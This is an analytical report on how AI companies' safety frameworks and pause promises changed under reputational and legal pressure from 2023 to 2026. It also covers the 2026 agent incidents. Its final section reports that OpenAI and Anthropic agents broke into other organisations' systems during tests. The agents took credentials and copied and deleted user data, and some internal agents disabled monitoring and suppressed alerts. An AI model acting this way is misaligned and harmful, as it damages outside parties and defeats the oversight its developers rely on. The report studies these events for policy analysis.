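In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development "on hold" or implement additional protocols, such as more precise tests. This version is often remembered as a promise to pause, but it allowed the company to use additional protocols instead. In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that its response plan "may involve" a hold.

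Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, ties the decision more closely to competitors. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release would probably add little risk. It can also judge its security adequate if comparable models have matching security. The framework explains that some protections benefit society much less if only one company adopts them.

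While the framework's hold-back promise got weaker, other parts became stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, calls the update a meaningful improvement. It praises new, lower thresholds that make the company act before a risk becomes severe, and tougher security against insiders and well-funded criminals.

Meta's case is the least clear of the four. Meta (2025) promised to "stop development" at the critical threshold. In the equivalent sentence of the April 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises only to implement the measures in a table. But the new document still makes development of a dangerous model conditional on safeguards that Meta has defined, implemented and validated, so the main change may be that the commitment is stated less plainly.

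Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. Under the old "uniquely enable" test, Meta could have argued that a model was not critical if a competitor's model could do the same thing. The 2026 test is whether a model would "substantially contribute", which a model can meet even if a competitor's has the same capability. Meta also added loss of control over AI to the risks it covers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous, which is accurate on these two points.

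### Why a promise to hold back is fragile

Suppose two developers have each promised to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready. If both keep the promise, customers wait and each company loses $50 million. If only one does, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other. A company that breaks its promise loses customers, staff and goodwill worth $300 million. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars.

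| | Competitor holds back | Competitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | −50 | −1,000 |
| Developer releases | 1,000 − 300 = +700 | −300 |

The developer does better by releasing, whatever its competitor does. The competitor faces the same choice, so both release and lose $300 million each. If both had held back, each would have lost $50 million. Reputational pressure would prevent this only if a broken promise cost more than $1.05 billion.

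Reputational pressure may also weaken once several companies have broken the same promise, because disappointed customers and staff then have no better company to move to. If the reputational loss fell to $40 million when both companies released, each would be better off than if both had held back, while the people exposed to the danger would be worse off. The companies would then no longer share an interest in agreeing to hold back.

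A company can also do itself less harm by rewriting a promise in advance than by breaking it. A promise to hold back barely constrains a company while its models are far from the threshold, so the company can make the promise early, get credit for it, and reconsider as the threshold approaches. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

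Anthropic itself makes a similar argument, calling the difficulty a collective action problem. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. OpenAI and Google also added provisions about competitors to their rules, which a company acting only on its own view of the danger would have less reason to do. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another, their standards could all decline together.

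But the argument from profit is too strong if it means that companies drop every promise that costs them money. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop these filters at a reasonable cost. This is one company's account of itself, and it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the same month. Still, it fits a more limited version of the argument, in which companies keep promises with a moderate, predictable cost and abandon those that could one day lose them their place in the market.

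### The case for dropping unilateral promises

Anthropic argues in its defence that the old promise was unworkable, regardless of its effect on profits. The policy's highest levels might have required security that no company can achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to wait for such security might have to wait indefinitely.

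The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that they are safe, but passing does not establish that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. A threshold is a poor trigger for a very expensive pause if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

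Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose. Openly backing away from the promise was probably better, because outsiders can read the new policy and know roughly when Anthropic would and would not wait. They would have known less if Anthropic had kept a promise it could privately avoid.

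The most contentious part of the defence is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because careless companies would then set the pace. This may be true, but any company in a race would like to believe it, and it assumes that the others would carry on regardless. If Anthropic's 2023 policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, as the company believes, a pause might have had some influence too. Competitors would probably be less willing to copy a pause than a framework, though, because they would have to give up much more.

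Anthropic now offers more information in place of the promise. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report assessing how dangerous its models are and explaining why it is going ahead. If it justifies a decision partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. Anthropic has set goals for better safeguards in a public roadmap and promises to grade itself against them. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

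These are substantial additions, although Anthropic controls much of the process. The roadmap's goals are not binding. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge it. No model met that condition in February 2026.

Replacing a hold-back promise with reporting also leaves third parties more dependent on how other people react. The promise, if the company keeps it, protects them even if nobody is watching, whereas a report that a model is dangerous protects them only if someone reads it and can make the company change course. Anthropic hopes that publicising the gap between its safeguards and its recommendations will encourage better policy, so its case for transparency depends partly on legislators eventually acting on what it publishes.

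### Which of the four measures moved

The largest change was in the number of AI companies with a published safety framework, which rose from zero in the summer of 2023 to twelve by the spring of 2025. Several companies published theirs in a rush before the Paris summit, which is the best evidence that public expectations, rather than a general change in attitude, led them to publish when they did.

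The content of safety frameworks changed somewhat, partly because companies borrowed from each other. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Competitors can copy a public framework, and its publication makes it awkward for them to claim that its contents are impossible. This pressure spread headings and procedures much more than firm limits or independent checks.

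Nobody knows how much reputational pressure affected whether developers kept their safety commitments. Anthropic's filters are a plausible example of it working, but the scores for the White House commitments have no baseline to compare against, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its safety framework.

Reputational pressure did little to preserve promises that were burdensome to keep. Anthropic had more to lose than most developers because it had built much of its public identity on caution. When it rewrote its policy, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises could be relied on. Anthropic did not restore the old promise despite the criticism, and the July edition of its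 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

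## What changed once laws made commitments binding

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which they still write themselves. Before then, a developer that ignored its framework only broke a promise. In the European Union, by contrast, outside experts wrote a code of practice, and developers chose whether to sign it.

### How a company's own words become law

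*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. In the law's opening findings, the legislature said that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough to protect the public.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including outside evaluations, the review of safeguards before a release, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. A company could probably cover outside evaluations by explaining why it rarely uses them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own practices, and says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

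The same fine can strengthen one promise and eliminate another, as the example of Tarn Labs, the invented developer, shows. Suppose Tarn now has more than $500 million in revenue, and its promise of four-week tests earns it $300,000 a year in goodwill. In one year out of four, a rushed release would make Tarn break the promise and lose $400,000 in goodwill. Tarn could ensure it keeps the promise by spending $150,000 a year on spare testing staff. The table shows its average yearly gain in thousands of dollars.

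| | Promise without spare staff | Promise with spare staff | No promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| $1 million fine, certain | −50 | 150 | 0 |
| $1 million fine, 10% likely | 175 | 150 | 0 |

Without a fine, Tarn does best by making the promise and sometimes breaking it. If a fine is certain whenever Tarn breaks the promise, keeping spare staff is worthwhile, so Tarn keeps its word every year. But if the staff cost $400,000, Tarn would respond to a certain fine by withdrawing the promise. A fine that Tarn expects to pay only one time in ten doesn't change what Tarn does in either case.

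If companies expect to be fined for breaking their safety commitments, California's SB 53 gives them a reason to keep those that are easy to guarantee and drop those that are hard to guarantee. The law mainly helps ensure that companies follow their safety frameworks, while the content of those frameworks still depends largely on reputational pressure.

### New frameworks around the legal deadlines

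The best-known large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all had safety frameworks before the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law could hardly raise adoption among them. It also put little pressure on the companies that had failed to publish frameworks after the Seoul summit, because most of them were either based abroad or probably below California's compute threshold.

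Several large developers wrote new documents or revised existing ones. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, Google DeepMind revised its framework that year, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. OpenAI's timing fits the European deadline better than the Californian one, since the EU's enforcement powers began that August.

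The date of a policy change alone is weak evidence that a law caused it. Anthropic has published a new version of its voluntary policy about every four months since 2023, so a revision within two months of any given deadline would be unremarkable. The evidence is stronger when a company cites the law as its reason. OpenAI writes that its new framework explains how the company fulfils its regulatory obligations, which leaves little doubt that the laws caused the document to exist. But neither the document nor its date shows whether the laws also changed how OpenAI tests or protects its models.

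### OpenAI's text before and after

OpenAI still calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the comparison is between what the company promised there in April 2025 and what it was willing to put in a document California could enforce.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No release of a "High" capability model until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks | No release if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, unless further safeguards sufficiently minimise it |
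| Models not yet released | At "Critical" capability, safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | Covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
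| Oversight of the document | A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group | The legal department oversees updates; board-level bodies see material ones |

The legal document's clause on internal use closely follows the wording of SB 53, which suggests OpenAI's lawyers wrote little more than the statute required. The document also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the voluntary one.

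OpenAI removed mass persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then added a related risk, manipulation, to the legal document thirteen months later. American state laws do not require this, but CSIS notes that the European rules cover large-scale manipulation, so they are the likely cause. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and does not define levels of danger for it, although it does for the other three risks.

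The new text also has plenty of soft wording. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and it estimates risks with its new tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI wrote loosely before any fine was possible, so the threat of fines may not be the reason. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined what the voluntary document required of the company and what it merely allowed, and found no mitigation practice that OpenAI had bound itself to carry out.

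### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that calls itself an AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its own framework required.

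The disputed safeguards concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. A model that is also good at hacking might achieve those aims. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model widely internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gave this interpretation in April 2025 but qualified it with "probably".

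OpenAI had already given part of its reply in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. In a note there, the company said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so by its own reading it had not broken its promise.

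*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two replies from the critics. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone.

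OpenAI's own report gives the second argument some support. The company admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model still making new findings in difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That result does not establish the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept.

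OpenAI also handled uncertainty about two of the model's abilities differently. It could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It could not robustly measure autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the ability was absent. That conclusion spared the company an obligation it would have struggled to meet. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it concedes that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. OpenAI had said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that such reports would guide its decisions about deployment.

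In a dispute over what a safety framework requires, a court would have to decide whose reading counts. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for breaking the framework, although the fine depends on how serious the violation is. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but nobody has tested whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they instead accept what the company says it meant, a company will have good reason to write vaguely and explain its meaning later.

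If OpenAI's note changed the old rule, SB 53 would have required the company to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but it owed the public nothing further if the note only clarified the rule.

No official answer followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

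### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint concerned a promise in the new legal document. OpenAI had set out a scale of one to three for rating its models on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog, OpenAI had published no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The watchdog counted at least three violations.

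Whether this broke the law depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI says in its framework that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises to record the results of its assessments in a model report and to publish "details" when a model launches, but it never plainly promises to publish a number for each tier.

SB 53 strengthens the Midas Project's case, however. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, along with the results. A tier would very likely count as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If it did but kept them private, its public report may have been inadequate. If it never assigned them, it may have broken its framework, unless it can argue that doing so was not "practicable".

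The omission was more serious for some risks than for others.

| Risk in the legal framework | State of the tiers | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three defined tiers | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Three defined tiers | Biological and chemical |
| Manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three defined, mostly exploratory | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of it |

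Readers lost little information about cyberattacks from the missing number, because OpenAI defines its second tier in almost the same words as "High" in the older framework and had publicly rated Astra "Critical", one level above "High". There was no tier to publish for manipulation, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it. The substantial gap was in loss of control, because the older framework has no full assessment of it and the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier.

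OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. That may be how the company works, but it does not answer the complaint, because OpenAI had named the newer document as its framework under SB 53. Forlini found it unclear why the company had published a rating system and then not published any ratings.

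The gap may well have been an oversight by two teams working from separate documents. If so, it would cost little to fix, and the case is a poor test of whether a fine can make a company do something expensive.

### Why the watchdog and the attorney general need each other

The Midas Project, a watchdog, can't sue over a broken framework, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a missing risk tier isn't one. The group's practical options were to alert the attorney general and to publicise its findings.

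The attorney general has no inspectors, and the Midas Project compared OpenAI's system cards with the company's framework for free. In the workplace-safety cases that Johnson studied, officials found the violations and newspapers publicized them. In OpenAI's case, a private group found the alleged violation and officials had to decide whether to act.

Publicity also creates new legal risks. When a reporter asks OpenAI about a complaint, the company will usually want to say that it complied. Since January, it can be fined if that statement is materially false, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can decline to comment, but customers may take that as an admission. The Midas Project's accusation also matters more than it would have in 2024, because a business customer that tolerates a broken promise may still be wary of a supplier that breaks the law.

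A watchdog that relies on published documents can notice a missing rating but cannot tell whether a test was run badly. SB 53 also lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could later examine the redacted passages, but only if someone first gave him a reason to ask for them.

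The accusations also put less pressure on companies if officials never respond. OpenAI released Astra without published tiers seven months after the first complaint. This does not show that the company ignored that complaint, because the two complaints concerned different promises. But a company that feared a fine would probably have checked its later releases against its new framework. Either OpenAI checked and concluded that it complied, or the threat of a fine was too weak to prompt a check.

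### The European Code of Practice

In Europe, companies had less control over the wording of their commitments. Independent experts consulted companies, researchers and campaign groups, then drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show by other means that it meets its mandatory duties under the AI Act.

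More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Signatories got a simpler way to show compliance, because the Commission said it would focus on whether they followed the Code. It also said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. If it later fines a signatory, the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account. The value of that last benefit depends on how likely a fine is, and the Commission could not impose one before August 2026. Meta's refusal to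 sign therefore had few legal consequences during that year, although Meta gave up the goodwill that the others gained by signing.

A company that wants to weaken its European promises can only decline to sign some or all of the Code, which everyone can see, because it can't rewrite the Code itself. This seems to have produced firmer wording in at least one case. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the European Code that it finds in its yearly review, but it makes no matching promise for California. It also promises to consider every six months whether its European reports on its most capable models need updating.

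The Code relies less on public exposure than SB 53 does. Signatories give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. That may explain why IBM and Mistral signed the Code but do not appear on METR's list of published frameworks. Outside raters never see what a company submitted, so it can satisfy the European regulator and still get a poor grade from them.

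xAI's partial signature fits its conduct in California. In December 2025 it sued the state over a separate law on disclosing training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets. xAI evidently found it easier to accept rules about catastrophic risks than rules about where its data came from, perhaps because training data can expose a developer to copyright claims as well as help its competitors.

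### The information requests of August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August 2026. That year was an unusual test of how companies respond to a legal duty without a penalty.

Many companies did not appear to comply. The binding requests of 29 August about missing training-data summaries went to more than 30 companies. Publishing a summary is much easier than securing a model against spies, yet a legal duty and a year of public attention had not been enough to make these companies publish one.

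The figure can't be turned into a rate because nobody has said how many companies were subject to the duty. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave companies until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, so some of the recipients may not have been late. And a small company might not have known that the rule applied to it.

According to Mondaq, the requests require companies to provide the missing summaries and also to describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

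The Office can send a request simply to check compliance, so the companies that received the safety and security requests may have been complying fully. But it chose which companies received the training-data requests by their conduct. Companies that had joined its informal talks did not receive those requests, even if they too had published no summary. The Office therefore seems to have been more patient with companies that cooperated, whether or not they had signed the Code.

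If most of the 30 or so companies published a summary within a few months of receiving the request, that would be fairly good evidence that a credible penalty has an effect, because the duty was the same before and after the request and mainly the threat of a penalty had changed.

### Compliance before the first fine

By December 2026, no company was publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York and Illinois could not yet impose fines under their frontier laws. Everything companies had done to comply, from publishing frameworks to signing the Code, therefore came before any publicly known penalty.

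California's fine is so small for the largest developers that few of them can have complied because of its expected cost alone. They were also already doing much of what the laws require, so complying added little expense. Large companies employ lawyers to make sure they follow the law whether or not a fine is likely, and no developer wants to be the first that a court finds in breach. The early record is consistent with all of these explanations.

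The harder test comes when following a framework would delay an important release. Companies' behaviour may then depend on what they have learned about the regulator. Suppose a developer thinks the attorney general is equally likely to be strict, fining half of all publicly exposed violations, or lenient, fining 5%. It would put the chance of a fine for an exposed violation at 27.5%. If three such violations passed without a fine, the developer should lower the probability that he is strict from 50% to about 13%, and the chance of a fine for the next exposed violation to about 11%.

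Enforcement takes time, so a few months of silence are much weaker evidence than three closed cases. The attorney general's office may be investigating OpenAI's frameworks without saying so. It sued the company in November 2026 over the July break-in, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describe claims of public nuisance and deceptive or unfair business practices, and mention none under SB 53. Other developers now have reason to expect a lawsuit after a serious incident, but they can infer much less about the consequences of leaving out a risk tier.

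## The 2026 agent incidents: what developers did before and after authorities acted

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each revealed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step, had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Both companies stopped some of their work within days. Most official inquiries came weeks or months later, so comparing the dates is a rough test of whether developers act only when an authority makes them.

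### Who was harmed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over several days in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its messaging platform. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on other online services.

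Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations since April. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another took a security company's credentials, and the model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems. In a later post, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and disclosed that the model in the database case had copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

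### How the companies came to disclose

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. Because Hugging Face was already talking to the public and to investigators, OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet.

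Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. It began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, found the first three incidents by the next day, and told the public on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so a company that feared only embarrassment could have apologised to them privately and hoped the incidents stayed secret.

Disclosure may still have helped Anthropic's reputation. An outside testing partner already knew about the incidents, so the story might have leaked. Disclosing nine days after OpenAI was also less embarrassing than going first. Anthropic's post listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic.

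The third route to disclosure was a government report, which left the developer no choice about whether to disclose. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

Both companies' first accounts were too favourable. Anthropic had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in its models. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that their behaviour was misaligned. It found the fourth incident while collecting records for an outside review by METR, and widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million. OpenAI said in its first notice that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Five weeks later it conceded that one of its teams had seen agents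 reach the internet without permission as early as late May.

Both companies were in a hurry in July, so these errors may have been innocent. But Anthropic might not have found the January incident so soon, or at all, if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

### The order of events

| 2026 | Disclosure and press coverage | Company action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | None known | Law enforcement receives Hugging Face's report |
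| 19–21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | OpenAI halts the evaluation, then other research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | None announced |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations and notifies victims | None announced |
| Late July to mid-August | UK AI Security Institute reports another Claude incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and slows Astra; Anthropic pauses its riskier training | None announced against either company |
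| 18–31 August | OpenAI, then Anthropic, describe their training pauses; OpenAI publishes a technical report | OpenAI restarts its largest run on 28 August | Fifteen American states demand answers from OpenAI; EU sends its first information requests |
| Early to mid-September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | California announces a formal investigation |
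| Late September | Press reports new trouble with OpenAI's agents | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | White House accord, 29 September; California subpoena, 30 September |
| October | OpenAI reports that internal agents could disable monitoring | Companies answer official questions | EU requests details of the incidents |
| 16 November | National press covers the suit | OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out | California sues OpenAI |
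| December | Bloomberg reports EU plans | None announced | EU reviews the companies' replies |

The pauses were limited in scope. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked how models behaved in smaller runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and that most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

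### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

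IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The state alleges under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. A public nuisance claim fits these incidents well because the victims need not be OpenAI's customers. According to the complaint, the benefit to society of testing without proper safeguards does not justify the danger to companies, government bodies and people online.

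The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI reportedly told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those cases each counted as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A new model would bring in that much in under four hours, by the earlier estimate for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But California courts have sometimes counted violations of this law by the number of people misled. If a million people were misled, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

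The other remedies may matter more. The state is asking for injunctions that would change how OpenAI tests its models, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be as hard to calculate as the gain from skipping a test.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety and calls the break-in one of 80 known incidents. The 80 are OpenAI's own reports of losing control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. No court had ruled on any of the claims by December 2026.

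Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures. Besides the 80 cases, Bonta cites a report from early October in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. His office also told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. Other developers could conclude from the case that they should answer investigators more fully or that they should keep fewer written records.

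### Other official inquiries

In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, online by 24 August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states wanted answers about the break-in. The office said OpenAI had released an experimental model in July, but according to OpenAI, the pre-release model involved was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The states had good reason to ask questions, but they evidently still knew little about what had happened.

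Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the incidents, over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company and its chief executive of putting speed to market ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that after the incidents, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without outside oversight. If granted, the injunction could delay OpenAI long before any trial.

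The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, as an official confirmed, according to Reuters's 30 September report *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incidents can't have prompted it, though they may have widened it.

In Europe, both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked in October for more details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. This is the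 clearest case in the episode of legal power achieving more than voluntary cooperation, though it gave officials more information rather than changing how the companies test.

Bloomberg reported in December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

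Any proceedings would face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the European coverage argue that the regulator therefore has no authority over testing. Article 55, however, requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. The exemption would probably help OpenAI more with its internal prototype than with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part but was already available to customers.

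### The new voluntary promises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, rejected a coordinated slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that laboratories should shut if their experiments are unsafe, and that developers are liable for the damage their models do.

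Outside evaluators could notice a skipped test that customers and journalists would never hear about. The pressure this creates depends on whether the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the Claude incidents gives some idea of possible terms, though it does not provide permanent access. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

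On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Several investigations were under way when the companies signed, so they may have hoped to show that new laws were unnecessary.

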